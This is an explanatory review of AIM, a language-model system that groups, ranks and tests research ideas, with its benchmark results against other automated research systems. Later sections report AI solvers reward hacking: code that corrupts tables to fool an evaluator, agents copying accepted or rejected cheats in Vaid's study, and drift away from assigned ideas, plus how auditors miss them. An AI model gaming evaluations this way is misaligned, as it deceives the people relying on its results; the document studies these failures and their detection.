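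Where scores cluster, they support a simple rule, since a more elaborate way of choosing would have little to gain. The scores also don't show a general advantage for written ideas. AdaEvolve and EvoX, which search over programs, did better than ScientistOne on both LLM-SQL and TXN. The AdaEvolve and EvoX scores come from those systems' own papers and were obtained with an earlier Gemini model, but ScientistOne's results on that model were almost the same as those in the table. The DeepScientist row is weak evidence about upper confidence bounds, because Meng and colleagues describe the version they ran as a single agent with separate coding and writing skills.

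They also varied the search, running each setting once and recording the best score found anywhere in the run. When ScientistOne kept all five branches instead of the best two, its EPLB score rose from 0.1287 to 0.1461, its LLM-SQL score fell from 0.7299 to 0.7092, and its other three scores barely changed. Dropping the weaker branches, the rule's central step, therefore did not consistently improve scores.

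Adding branches helped most on TXN, where the score rose from 3,636 with five branches to 4,082 with ten and 4,255 with twenty. Meng and colleagues conclude that adding branches is the most efficient way to use more computing on tasks with many possible strategies. But five branches reached 4,348 when each got eight evaluations instead of four. That run was allowed 200 evaluations, half as many as the run with twenty branches, so on this task more work on each idea helped more than adding ideas. Three runs at the standard setting scored between 3,636 and 3,906, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

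In another test on five past Kaggle competitions, ScientistOne reached the standard for two gold and two silver medals, compared with one gold and two silvers for DeepScientist. DeepScientist scored better in the two competitions where both systems earned silver.

### Where fixed rules run into trouble

Choi and colleagues argue that existing idea-driven systems store ideas too rigidly. Arbor stores them in a tree, where each idea has one parent. Suppose one direction in the tree aims to reduce memory traffic and another aims to use wider processor instructions, and both lead to a form of tiling. The two tiling ideas sit in different parts of the tree, although a result for one is evidence about the other. Arbor can pass lessons between them through the root, but it doesn't regroup the ideas. DeepScientist's list has no groups, and ScientistOne builds each round around the current winners.

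A fixed structure can also suit one kind of research and fail on another. When Meng and colleagues first ran The AI Scientist-v2 on the five systems problems, most runs trained neural networks instead of improving the program, because the instructions for its stages were written for machine-learning projects. They had to rewrite the stages' goals and change the prompts in 14 places. But a fixed structure is easier for a person to follow than one that a model changes in every round.

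Choi and colleagues object that fixed selection rules don't use the evidence about what an idea proposes. ScientistOne is the clearest example. If the branches that scored 61 and 66 both use tiling and the one that scored 48 tries something new, the rule keeps both tiling branches and drops the only alternative after four evaluations. A solution-driven search gets stuck in this way, and ScientistOne can too, even though its ideas are written down. DeepScientist has less of this problem because its reviewer reads each proposal, but it still reduces the text to three numbers before the rule chooses. Choi and colleagues criticise Arbor for a different reason, which is that its model chooses without first writing down an explicit estimate of how promising each idea is.

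A solver's code may also fail to carry out the idea, and even plain coding failures can distort the record. Experts who examined 300 of DeepScientist's failed tests found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors, so those failures were not evidence against the ideas. About half of the coding agent's first attempts were incomplete, mostly because of timeouts, and Weng and colleagues had to make the system rerun each program itself before accepting a report of success.

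Code that runs properly but tests something other than the intended idea is harder to detect. Arbor tells its executors to stay with their hypothesis. ScientistOne's integrity audit compares the finished paper with the code, which does not establish whether the code matches the original idea. A mismatch can be especially harmful under ScientistOne's rule because only two branches survive each round, so a high score credited to the wrong idea can shape most of the ideas that follow.

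## How AIM lets a language model manage the ideas

Choi and colleagues argue that a language model should manage the ideas, because it can redo this work in every round as new evidence arrives and can consider what the ideas propose as well as their scores. For example, if two tiling ideas do well on the attention task, the model can group them with an untested third idea that relies on the same effect. It can then test the third idea or decide to spend no more of the budget on tiling.

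Each round follows the same eight steps, shown here in the order of the paper's pseudocode.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Planner | Branches left, scores, clusters and lessons so far | Number of branches for the round |
| Organize | The task, the whole pool with its scores, the previous clusters | Two to five clusters |
| Estimate | The clusters and their results, then the untested ideas in each | A rank for every cluster and untested idea |
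| Dispatch | The clusters, the ranks and the number of branches | One untested idea for each branch |
| Solvers | The task and one idea each | Code, a score and a log |
| Solution Auditor | Each idea with its code, score and log | Valid results, matched to what the code does |
| Lesson extraction | The valid results | Short lessons, added to a memory |
| Expand | The pool, the results and the lessons | Up to three new ideas per branch |

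The rounds continue until AIM has used all its branches or run out of time. It then returns the solution with the highest valid score.

### How many ideas to test in each round

On Flash Attention, each of the 25 branches gets 12 executions. AIM fixes this number before the run starts, so it can't give extra executions to a promising idea. It can only open another branch on a related idea.

The Resource Planner decides how many branches to run side by side. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the numbers of branches in successive rounds, then

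B₁ = 5, 3 ≤ Bₜ ≤ 10 in every later round, and B₁ + B₂ + … = 25.

The first round leaves 20 branches. The model could spread them over two rounds of ten, for three rounds in total, or over four rounds of three and two of four, for seven in total. Both plans allow 25 tests, but before committing its last branches, the model sees new results twice in the short plan and six times in the long one. The long plan takes more time because branches within a round run in parallel, while the rounds run one after another. With seven rounds, the six-hour limit allows an average of 51 minutes per round.

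The planner is also a language model. Before each round after the first, it receives the scores so far, a summary of the clusters and the lessons from earlier tests, and it writes a plan for the rest of the run. AIM carries out only the next round of that plan, and then the planner writes a new one. Every plan must use all the remaining branches, so the planner can't stop early when the score levels off. Choi and colleagues report that the planner tended to choose fewer than five branches per round.

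### The first ideas

AIM gets its first ideas from ScientistOne's ideator, which works from the task's instructions and a research brief. ScientistOne bases that brief on a literature search, but for AIM, Choi and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write it from the task description. The ideator proposes candidates, and a critic removes those that are impractical or conflict with the task's requirements, leaving about ten ideas.

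The examples in the AIM paper include the first two rounds of a run on Flash Attention. The run started with ten untested ideas.

### Grouping the ideas

In the Organize step, the model receives the title, abstract and latest score of every idea in the pool, along with the parent of any idea that grew out of an earlier one. It must divide the pool into two to five clusters and put each idea in exactly one. Choi and colleagues tell the model to group ideas that share a mechanism, an assumption or an approach, and to avoid catch-all groups. For each cluster, the model writes a short label, a theme of one to three sentences and a reason for the grouping.

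The model sorted the ten starting ideas for Flash Attention into three clusters. Four ideas concerned memory, tiling and data layout. Three relied on AVX-512, the processor instructions that handle sixteen numbers at once. The other three proposed faster ways to compute exponentials and similar functions.

The model regroups the whole pool of ideas into clusters each round. It is given the previous clusters but may split, merge or rename them, and it can group ideas with different parents, which Arbor's tree does not allow. In one full run on Flash Attention, the model proposed eight cluster themes and tested ideas from seven of them. Narrower clusters gradually replaced a broad one about wide instructions, including one about low-precision arithmetic and another about keeping more data in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. On the Fourier-transform task, the search covered only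 four themes. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the tasks.

Redrawing the clusters also changes how much evidence a direction appears to have, even without any new test. Suppose a cluster holds three tested tiling ideas and four untested ideas about low precision. The whole cluster counts as tested, with the tiling scores as its record. If the model splits the cluster in the next round, low precision becomes an untested direction and may get a branch. The split could correct a poor grouping or it could be arbitrary, and AIM has no separate check to determine which.

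### Ranking the clusters and ideas

In the Estimate step, the model first ranks the clusters, then ranks the untested ideas within each one. Rank 1 is the most promising. Ideas or clusters can tie, and the next rank follows without a gap, as in 1, 2, 2, 3.

The model ranks the clusters using their labels and themes, the number of ideas in each, how many of those AIM has tested, and their average and best scores. Choi and colleagues tell it to give a good rank to a cluster with a high best score and a bad rank to one with many poor results. If a cluster has no results, they tell the model to judge how well its theme addresses the task's known bottlenecks.

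Within a cluster, the model compares the ideas' titles, hypotheses and abstracts. It should favour ideas with a specific, testable mechanism and mark down those that are vague or repeat existing themes.

In the first round on Flash Attention, the model had no scores, so it relied on its existing knowledge of the problem. It put memory and tiling first because the full table of comparisons requires moving a lot of data through memory. AVX-512 came second, since it speeds up the calculations in the inner loop. The model put faster exponentials last because it predicted smaller gains from them.

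A rank holds less information than the three scores DeepScientist gives each idea. It doesn't show how much better the first idea is than the second. It also merges an idea's expected score and its novelty into a single order, while DeepScientist keeps exploration value as a separate number.

### Choosing what to test

Dispatch also works in two stages. In the first, the model assigns each branch to a cluster and labels that choice "exploit" if the cluster has already produced results, or "explore" if it has had few tests. The model also gives each branch a second explore or exploit label for the choice of idea within the cluster.

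In the second stage, the model fills the branches one at a time. To exploit, it picks the top-ranked untested idea in the cluster, or another whose parent scored well. To explore, it must pick a lower-ranked idea, preferably one with a mechanism that AIM hasn't tried. It sees which ideas it has already assigned, so two branches never test the same one.

In the third round of a run on the data-selection task, AIM both exploited and explored within the leading cluster, whose ideas selected training examples by properties such as their source. One branch exploited the top-ranked idea, which refined the best method so far by also considering answer length. Another explored the idea ranked fifth of six, which grouped examples by vocabulary instead of source. The top-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the fifth-ranked idea scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

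Choi and colleagues make the model state these choices because earlier studies found that language-model agents often fail to explore systematically. Across the five software tasks, the model explored more in early rounds and exploited more in later ones. They take this as a sign that the model adapts to the evidence, but part of the shift follows from how exploration and exploitation are defined. Before the first round, no cluster has results to exploit, and untested clusters become rarer as a run goes on.

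Exploring within a cluster also differs from exploration in Bayesian optimisation, which favours settings where the prediction is uncertain. AIM's model explores by testing a poorly ranked idea, but the idea may rank poorly because it is vague or repetitive, in which case the test reveals little. Preferring untried mechanisms helps, but the model must still skip the top-ranked idea when exploring, even if that idea is bold and detailed.

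In the first round on Flash Attention, the model chose for branch 0 an idea tied for the top rank in the memory cluster, which was to keep one side of the comparison and the running totals in the processor's registers while streaming the remaining data. For branch 3, the first stage of Dispatch had called for exploration within the AVX-512 cluster, but the model still chose the top-ranked idea there. Its stated reason was that a special first-round rule required this choice.

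The five branches scored 0.764, 0.720, 0.753, 0.741 and 0.730. Based on Xu and colleagues' timings for the baseline and the human reference, a score of 0.764 corresponds to a program that runs in roughly 35 milliseconds, about 22 times faster than the baseline. These figures are approximate because Choi and colleagues re-timed the baseline and the human reference on their own machines.

### Testing the ideas and keeping the lessons

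AIM assigns each idea its own solver, which it takes from ScientistOne. According to Meng and colleagues, the solver works in an isolated environment where it can edit files, run commands and look up background material, and it keeps a log of its experiments. Failed attempts count towards the solver's share of executions.

In AIM's pseudocode, the solver receives the task and the idea, but no code from earlier branches. If the real system works the same way, progress passes from one round to the next only as text, whereas solution-driven systems and Arbor pass on the code itself. To improve on the 0.764 program, an AIM solver would first have to rebuild it from a description. This could help AIM avoid being tied to the details of an earlier implementation, but it would also use executions to repeat work that an earlier branch had already done.

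After the audit, AIM extracts lessons from the valid results. A lesson might record an implementation choice that worked, a bottleneck that remains or a failure to avoid. Each has a tag, such as "simd" for instructions that process several values at once, and may include a link to a related idea. On the data-selection task, the lessons were to select examples by source and length and to avoid an approach called generative probing. Keeping lessons is an idea that Choi and colleagues took from evolutionary systems such as AdaEvolve and EvoX.

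In the paper's formula, the memory permanently keeps the lessons from every round. But the prompts contain a consolidated list with a maximum length, so the model may not see every lesson during a long run.

Expand uses the results and lessons to add ideas to the pool. The model considers one branch at a time, along with the other branches' results from the same round and the three best and three worst ideas of the run. It can propose four kinds of idea:

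- a refinement, which keeps what worked in a successful idea and addresses what still limits it;
- a combination, which adds something from another branch or from a lesson;
- a repair, which fixes the cause of a failure;
- a new direction, which has no parent idea.

Every combination must name the one branch or lesson it draws on, and AIM drops it if that source doesn't exist. Each branch can produce at most three proposals, so a five-branch round can add up to 15 ideas. At that rate, a run with 25 branches would end with about 85 ideas in the pool and would have tested at most 25. AIM never tests ideas from the final round.

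### The second round on Flash Attention

By the second round, the pool had grown from 10 ideas to 22. The round had four branches, and the model divided the pool into five clusters:

| Rank | Cluster | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory layout and loading data in advance | 6 | 1 | 0.764 |
| 1 | AVX-512 and wider inner loops | 6 | 2 | 0.764 |
| 2 | Fast maths and approximate exponentials | 5 | 2 | 0.753 |
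| 2 | Use of registers and parallel instructions | 5 | 1 | 0.720 |
| 3 | Skipping parts of the calculation | 4 | 0 | – |

These figures are not fully consistent. The clusters add up to 26 ideas and six tests, but the pool held 22 ideas and only five branches had run. The best score, 0.764, appears in two clusters, but only one branch had reached it. The model may have put some ideas in two clusters, against its instructions, or the audit may have left two versions of an idea in the pool. Either way, the two leading clusters seem to be tied because both include the same result.

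For branch 0, the model exploited the AVX-512 cluster. It chose the second-ranked of four ideas over the first because the second-ranked idea's parent had achieved the best score of the first round by dividing the work into blocks. The new idea would also draw on a lesson from another branch by replacing a loop over 64 numbers with four AVX-512 instructions, each handling sixteen.

For branch 3, the model explored the cluster it had ranked last, which was to skip parts of the calculation using a cut-off that depended on the data. The model had flagged this approach as doubtful because deciding what to skip interrupts the regular flow of work that makes wide instructions fast.

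The four branches scored 0.846, 0.850, 0.889 and 0.450. Three of them beat the first round's best score of 0.764. Using the same approximate timings as for the first round, the best program's running time fell from about 35 milliseconds to 21, which took it from 22 to 36 times faster than the baseline. AIM had used at most 108 of its 300 executions by then. Choi and colleagues explain the model's choices only for branches 0 and 3, so the example doesn't show why it picked the idea for branch 2, which produced the new best score.

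Branch 3's program was slower than the human reference, which scores 0.5. The idea chosen for exploration also finished last in the printed third-round examples for Radix Sort and NTT Butterfly, with scores of 0.536 and 0.460 against new best scores of 0.661 and 0.559. It came first only on the data-selection task. Because AIM keeps only the best solution, exploration can be worthwhile even if it often fails, but four selected examples are too few to show how often it helps.

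### Rules written into the prompts

Choi and colleagues contrast AIM's choices with fixed selection rules and heuristics, but their printed prompts contain many rules, written in English instead of arithmetic. In branch 0, the model appeared to use judgement when it preferred the second-ranked idea, but this choice followed written advice in the prompt for that step that an idea with a high-scoring parent is often the right one to exploit, even if another idea has a better rank.

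In the first round, the model must exploit by testing the top-ranked ideas. That round always has five of the 25 branches, so a fixed rule determines which ideas get a fifth of the budget. The rule applies only in the second stage of Dispatch, so the first stage can still label a branch as exploring, as it did with branch 3. If the paper's count of actions uses those labels, it overstates how much the first round explored.

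In every round, the instructions tell the model that it fails the purpose of the search if it puts all branches in one cluster or labels every action as exploitation. This pushes the model to keep exploring even in the last round. Exploration can still produce the best solution then, but no later test can use what the model learns from it.

The Resource Planner's prompt lists four preferred plans:

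- a long series of rounds with three branches each;
- five to ten rounds with three to five branches each;
- a broad start followed by smaller rounds;
- two or three large rounds.

The first two plans favour small rounds, so the planner's tendency to choose fewer than five branches may come from the prompt as much as from the evidence. In the prompt, three branches is only a preferred minimum and the hard minimum is one, although Choi and colleagues give three as the minimum elsewhere in the paper.

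The printed prompts may not be the exact ones that produced the results. The first-round rule calls for the idea with the highest predicted score, although AIM now uses ranks, and the planner's prompt also has a place for predicted scores. Both look like remnants of an earlier version. In the data-selection example, the model cites lessons as a reason for how it ranked the clusters, but the printed prompt for that step doesn't list lessons as an input.

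The mix of new ideas shows the effect of a hand-written rule most clearly. Across the five software tasks, 35–41% of the ideas from Expand were combinations, 29–32% were new directions, 24–31% were refinements, and the few others were repairs. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't come to rely on a single way of generating ideas.

The model may propose only one idea of each kind per branch. After a successful test, it can propose a refinement, a combination and a new direction. After a failed test, it can propose a repair instead of a refinement. If it always proposed all three, a third of its ideas would be combinations, a third new directions, and a third refinements or repairs, which is close to the reported mix.

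The rule also limits the share of new ideas that can be of any one kind. Between the first and second rounds on Flash Attention, the pool gained twelve ideas from five branches. If all twelve came from Expand, at most five of them, or 42%, could have been of the same kind. The reported share of combinations is just below that limit.

Under the instructions, the model should propose a new direction only when it has no improvement to offer within the cluster. Yet it proposed new directions about as often as refinements, which suggests that it often did so just to fill the available places. The slight tilt toward combinations may come from the model itself. Running AIM without the limit of one idea per kind would show whether the balance stays this even, but Choi and colleagues report no such test.

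## Does the code test the idea it was meant to test?

AIM learns about an idea only from the score of the code that a solver writes for it. Suppose an idea for the attention task is to store numbers at low precision. The solver tries this, fails the accuracy check, returns to full precision and gets a good score by tiling instead. If AIM credits that score to low precision, it may rank the low-precision cluster first and give it three more branches, which would use 36 of the run's 300 executions. Choi and colleagues warn that such errors would mislead AIM most when the branch scores well.

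Solvers can depart from an idea without intending to cheat. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at automated research, describes "implementation drift", in which an agent that meets a technical obstacle moves towards a simpler, more familiar solution. In one case, the idea was to combine two existing methods in a single AI model. The agent hit computing limits after only 1% of the training steps, so it decided to simplify the training script.

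### The Solution Auditor

AIM's safeguard is the Solution Auditor, a language model that checks each branch's result before later steps can use it. The auditor reads the task's instructions, the idea as the solver received it, the final code and the evaluator's output. It can raise any of four flags:

| Flag | What the auditor looks for | What AIM does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Code that does nothing, returns constants or copies the baseline | Discards the result |
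| Task mismatch | An idea, and therefore code, that solves a different problem, such as giving an approximate answer where the task requires an exact one | Discards the result |
| Reward hacking | Code that manipulates or reverse-engineers the evaluator to raise its score | Discards the result |
| Idea mismatch | Code that ignores the idea and does something unrelated | Rewrites the idea to fit the code and keeps the score |

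A discarded result adds nothing to the record of scores or the lesson memory, and AIM can't return it as the final solution. Its executions still count toward the budget, so each discarded branch on Flash Attention uses 4% of it. AIM also discards code that has an idea mismatch together with any other flag.

When idea mismatch is the only flag, the auditor writes a new version of the idea based on the code, and AIM attaches the score and any lessons to that version. This saves a result that may be useful even though the code tested a different idea from the one intended. In AIM's pseudocode, the original idea stays in the pool without a score, but Choi and colleagues don't discuss whether a later round can choose it again.

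### Rewriting an idea about exponentials

One of Choi and colleagues' examples comes from Flash Attention, which computes many exponentials. A program can compute them with the standard exponential function or with a custom approximation, a short polynomial that suits AVX-512 instructions. The polynomial uses the same multiply-and-add units in the processor as the rest of the inner loop. The hypothesis was that this would slow the loop down, so the assigned idea was to use AVX-512 with larger tiles but keep the standard function.

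The solver's final code had the larger tiles and the AVX-512 instructions, but it also used a custom approximation. The auditor flagged an idea mismatch with a confidence of 1.0 and changed the hypothesis to the claim that larger tiles, AVX-512 and a custom approximation together would make the program faster. Choi and colleagues argue that without this change, the best-supported claim recorded in the pool for the run would have been that the standard function was superior, and AIM would have exploited that claim in later rounds.

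The rewrite removed a false claim, but it may also have hidden a useful result. The original idea included an experiment plan, which was to build the custom approximation, make a second version with the standard function and compare their speeds. If the solver did this and kept the faster program, it carried out the idea properly and found that the hypothesis was wrong. The auditor could not have known, because its printed prompt includes only the final code. (The paper's formula also lists the solver's log as an input.)

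The rewritten idea doesn't compare the two functions. Its score measures how fast one program with a custom approximation runs, which doesn't establish that the approximation is faster than the standard function. But AIM's lesson step receives the log, so it might find the comparison there if the solver made one.

In a second example, the idea was to process sixteen queries side by side to avoid the slow step of adding up numbers within a register. The code arranged the calculation differently and did perform those additions, although it kept the idea's custom exponential. The auditor rewrote the idea to describe the actual arrangement. This stopped AIM from crediting the score to avoiding those additions, but AIM had used a whole branch without finding out whether avoiding them would help.

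In both examples, the auditor used a broader definition of a mismatch than the one in its prompt. The prompt defines a mismatch as code that "ignores the proposed idea and implements something unrelated", but both programs kept a substantial part of the idea. What counts as a mismatch therefore depends on the model's judgement, and another call to the same model might judge differently.

### Testing AIM without the auditor

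When Choi and colleagues removed the auditor, AIM's average score on Flash Attention fell from 90.5% to 87.6%. On AutoLab's original timings, a loss of 2.9 points means the program takes about 12% longer to run.

The version without the auditor used flagged results for lessons and new ideas, left mismatched ideas unchanged, and ignored the flags when computing the final score. The last change could only have raised its score, since a result that the auditor would have rejected could count as the best. It still did worse, which is some evidence that cleaner records led to a better search. But this evidence comes from one task, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of discarding bad results from that of rewriting ideas. A version that discarded mismatched results instead of rewriting their ideas would help to separate them.

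Choi and colleagues also report that the share of results flagged for idea mismatch fell sharply after the idea descriptions were rewritten from the code. They cite this drop to support an assumption in their mathematical analysis, that solvers implement ideas faithfully. The drop is weak evidence for that assumption, because rewriting a description doesn't change what the solver did. A description written from a piece of code will match that code almost automatically, and even a vague one would pass because it would contain little that the code could contradict.

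Choi and colleagues report no human check of the auditor's flags. A stronger test would have people read a sample of ideas and their programs, then count the mismatches the auditor missed and the flags it raised wrongly.

### How often models miss a mismatch

Research on published papers suggests that missed mismatches are a greater risk than false alarms. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, mostly from AI research. It then gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model AIM runs on, tied for the best result but found only 46.7% of the known discrepancies. On a sample of 20 papers, about 94% of the discrepancies that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were genuine.

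AIM's auditor has an easier job than the models tested in SciCoQA, because it compares a short proposal with the code for one task. Half of the papers in SciCoQA came to more than about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) with their code, and the models did worse as the input grew longer. The auditor therefore probably catches more than half of the mismatches.

The models struggled most when the code contained an important component that the paper left out. A solver could easily produce such a case by tiling the calculation as instructed and adding a faster exponential that the idea didn't mention. The exponential might account for most of the speedup, but AIM would credit tiling. Since the code does implement the idea, the auditor's prompt gives it no clear reason to object.

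Meng and colleagues audited 75 machine-written papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems. One check in their integrity audit was whether the method section matched the code. A language model compared the two several times for each paper, and the majority verdict counted. The results differed widely between systems. Method and code matched in 14 of the 15 papers by ScientistOne, their own system, 12 by AI-Researcher, 5 each by DeepScientist and The AI Scientist-v2, and 3 by AutoResearchClaw. The result for The AI Scientist-v2 is unreliable because its submitted files mixed the solution with code for running experiments.

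These rates don't measure how often solvers ignore their ideas, since a mismatch may arise only when the system writes its paper. AutoResearchClaw, for instance, wrote its papers without access to the solver's logic and invented descriptions of the algorithm. But the audit does show that a plausible score doesn't guarantee a match. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the reproduced value, yet the code contained none of the three mechanisms the paper described for scheduling database transactions.

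Meng and colleagues also sorted 95 discrepancies from the four systems other than The AI Scientist-v2. In 49 of them, part of the described method was missing or incomplete, and in 37 the code used a different kind of algorithm. In the other nine, the code appeared designed to mislead the evaluation. An auditor that followed AIM's prompt literally would flag only unrelated code and miss many of the incomplete implementations.

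### When the code matches the idea

Even a perfect auditor would leave some uncertainty about an idea's value, because two programs that implement the idea faithfully can score differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models implement the same written ideas many times, on tasks where a program learns to classify rows of a table. In a typical case, twelve programs for one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same test. Across the ideas, the standard deviation between faithful programs' scores was around one percentage point.

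The researchers then compared reusing a winning program with implementing its idea again from scratch. In one setup, the reused programs beat the original baseline by an average of 0.80 points and the new implementations by 0.35. In a more restricted setup, the gains were 0.48 and 0.10. Most of the difference between the two approaches came from a few tasks, and on the median task it was below 0.04 points.

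This comparison matters for AIM because its solvers seem to start each refinement from a written description, so a refinement may lose part of the original program's gain. The solvers can measure and revise their work over a dozen executions, which may reduce differences between implementations of the same idea. But AIM doesn't normally test an idea twice, so it can't measure how much of a score came from the implementation.

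### Exploits that get past the auditor

A missed reward hack is worse than a missed mismatch, because it makes the score meaningless. Meng and colleagues found the same exploit in programs written by three systems on LLM-SQL, their table-arranging task. The programs moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but corrupted the table. The evaluator checked the number of rows and characters, but not whether each value stayed in its column.

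Five model judges voted on each program. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so the audit didn't count those two as violations.

Choi and colleagues describe a single verdict for each result, with no vote. If each verdict had a 40% chance of catching an exploit, and three branches found it independently, the auditor would catch all three about 6% of the time. One miss can decide the run, because AIM returns the highest score it considers valid.

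Exploits also became more common when ScientistOne's solvers had more attempts. On LLM-SQL, Meng and colleagues' auditor flagged almost none of the solutions when each branch had four evaluations per round, about half with eight and about 70% with twenty. On Prism, another of their tasks, it flagged only 2–8% with eight or twenty. AIM allows 12 executions per branch on Flash Attention, so its solvers have enough attempts to find weaknesses in an evaluator. AutoLab should have fewer such weaknesses, since Xu and colleagues had already screened its tasks for exploits.

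### Whether a rejected cheat can spread

An exploit can also spread if other agents learn about it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

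Even after a reviewer rejected a cheat, the next agent often cheated too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read 172 cheats and approved only one. Each cheat was then shown to a different agent, along with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated. One likely reason is that the record still contained working code that passed the faulty test, whatever the reviewer's verdict.

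AIM removes most of this exposure, because its solvers don't see one another's code and flagged results don't enter the lesson memory. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. In another of the experiments, a new agent worked on a different problem with only an earlier agent's written notes. The new agent cheated 39% of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. Written notes therefore seem to spread cheating much less than direct exposure does, but AIM's notes are about the same task, where a description of an exploit would be more useful.

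AIM's separation may also be incomplete. In the printed prompts, the model that assigns branches receives past scores with their audit flags, and the step that writes new ideas receives the outcomes of all the round's branches. If those lists include discarded results, a high score from an exploit could still steer AIM toward the idea behind it, even without the code.

Vaid's results for accepted cheats apply more directly to exploits that the auditor misses. AIM would record such an exploit as a success, draw lessons from it and propose refinements, which later solvers would receive as legitimate ideas. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Choi and colleagues don't describe any step in which AIM reconsiders an earlier verdict.

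The risk also depends on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and none used Gemini. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

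## Does AIM find better solutions, and at what cost?

Choi and colleagues ran AIM and seven other systems on AutoLab's five software tasks, then ran AIM and the five strongest of the others on the three CUDA tasks and the two model-training tasks. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and attempted each task three times. A run on a software task ended after 300 executions or six hours, whichever came first. For the other tasks, the limits were 60 executions or 12 hours for CUDA, and 60 executions or 24 hours for model training.

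The comparison with ScientistOne is the cleanest because both systems use the same ideator, solver and research brief. Any difference in score should therefore come from how AIM manages, audits and learns from its ideas. The comparison with solution-driven systems is less even, because Choi and colleagues mention giving the brief only to the idea-driven ones. Claude Code wrote that brief, so the idea-driven systems also had some help from a second model.

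### The scores

The table below gives average scores with standard errors, in percent. The fourth column shows the best result from any system other than AIM and ScientistOne. The last column uses AutoLab's original timings to convert AIM's lead over ScientistOne into raw terms, so its figures for the first five tasks are approximate.

| Task | AIM | ScientistOne | Best other system | AIM's lead over ScientistOne |
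|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention (attention in C) | 90.5 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 3.1 | AdaEvolve, 85.3 ± 7.6 | 19% faster |
| Radix Sort (sorting integers) | 69.5 ± 2.3 | 68.7 ± 1.6 | AIRA (evolutionary), 66.7 ± 2.5 | 4% faster |
| FFT Rust (Fourier transform) | 56.5 ± 0.5 | 55.9 ± 0.4 | AIRA (tree search), 56.4 ± 0.1 | 12% faster |
| AES128 Ctr (encryption) | 66.4 ± 0.4 | 65.3 ± 0.2 | Arbor, 67.2 ± 0.1 | 8% faster |
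| Z-order Range Scan (counting points) | 52.1 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.2 | DeepScientist, 51.4 ± 1.9 | 12% faster |
| Moving MNIST World Model (predicting video) | 61.5 ± 0.9 | 57.3 ± 6.3 | Arbor, 33.7 ± 11.9 | 0.25 dB |
| Data Select IFEval (choosing training data) | 61.8 ± 3.2 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | AdaEvolve, 82.7 ± 7.1 | 1.7 points of accuracy |
| Huffman Decode (decompression) | 43.4 ± 1.3 | 43.0 ± 2.6 | Arbor, 37.0 ± 2.3 | 2% faster |
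| NTT Butterfly (number-theoretic transform) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 1.3 | AdaEvolve, 54.9 ± 0.9 | 21% faster |
| ICP Correspondence Step (matching 3D points) | 53.5 ± 0.5 | 52.1 ± 1.0 | DeepScientist, 55.7 ± 0.5 | 16% faster |

AIM came first on seven of the ten tasks, second on encryption and data selection, and third on matching 3D points. Its programs ran faster than the human reference on seven of the eight speed tasks, all but Huffman Decode. On the two model-training tasks, where matching the reference earns full marks, it covered about 60% of the distance from the baseline to the reference.

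The next table gives the averages. AdaEvolve and AIRA could not handle the video task, which requires several output files, so their published averages for the second group cover four tasks instead of five. The last column, calculated from the published scores, compares all the systems on those four tasks.

| System | Five software tasks | Five other tasks | Four tasks that all systems ran |
|---|---|---|---|
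| AIM | 67.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| ScientistOne | 65.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| AdaEvolve | 63.3 | – | 44.8 |
| AIRA (evolutionary) | 62.6 | – | – |
| DeepScientist | 61.9 | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| AIRA (tree search) | 61.7 | – | 42.2 |
| Arbor (three levels) | 60.6 | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| Arbor (two levels) | 58.4 | – | – |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 56.8 | – | – |
| EvoX | 54.7 | – | – |

AIM leads in every column. Below the top two, systems that search over ideas don't consistently beat those that search over programs. AdaEvolve and both versions of AIRA, which search over programs, did about as well as DeepScientist on the software tasks and better than Arbor, even though the idea-driven systems had the research brief.

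### Where the lead comes from

AIM outscores ScientistOne by 1.6 points on the software tasks and 4.9 points on the others. Flash Attention accounts for over half of the software margin, and data selection accounts for two-thirds of the margin on the other tasks. Without those two tasks, the margins would be 0.9 and 2.0 points.

Flash Attention contributes heavily to AIM's average lead partly because of the scoring scale. AIM's program beat ScientistOne's by 21% on NTT Butterfly and 19% on Flash Attention, but its score lead was only 2.1 points on the first, compared with 4.3 on the second. Across the eight speed tasks, AIM's programs were on average about 12% faster than ScientistOne's. That figure describes the advantage better than the average score does, because it gives the same speedup the same weight on every task.

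In data selection, AIM's 61.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 44.2% on IFEval, and ScientistOne's 45.1% corresponds to 42.5%. IFEval tests whether a language model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. AutoLab uses a strict measure, which *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) defines as the percentage of prompts for which the model follows every instruction. IFEval has 541 prompts, according to *DIAL* (2026), and the individual scores that Choi and colleagues report all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 541. So on average, the model trained on AIM's selection answered about 239 prompts correctly, and the one trained on ScientistOne's answered 230.

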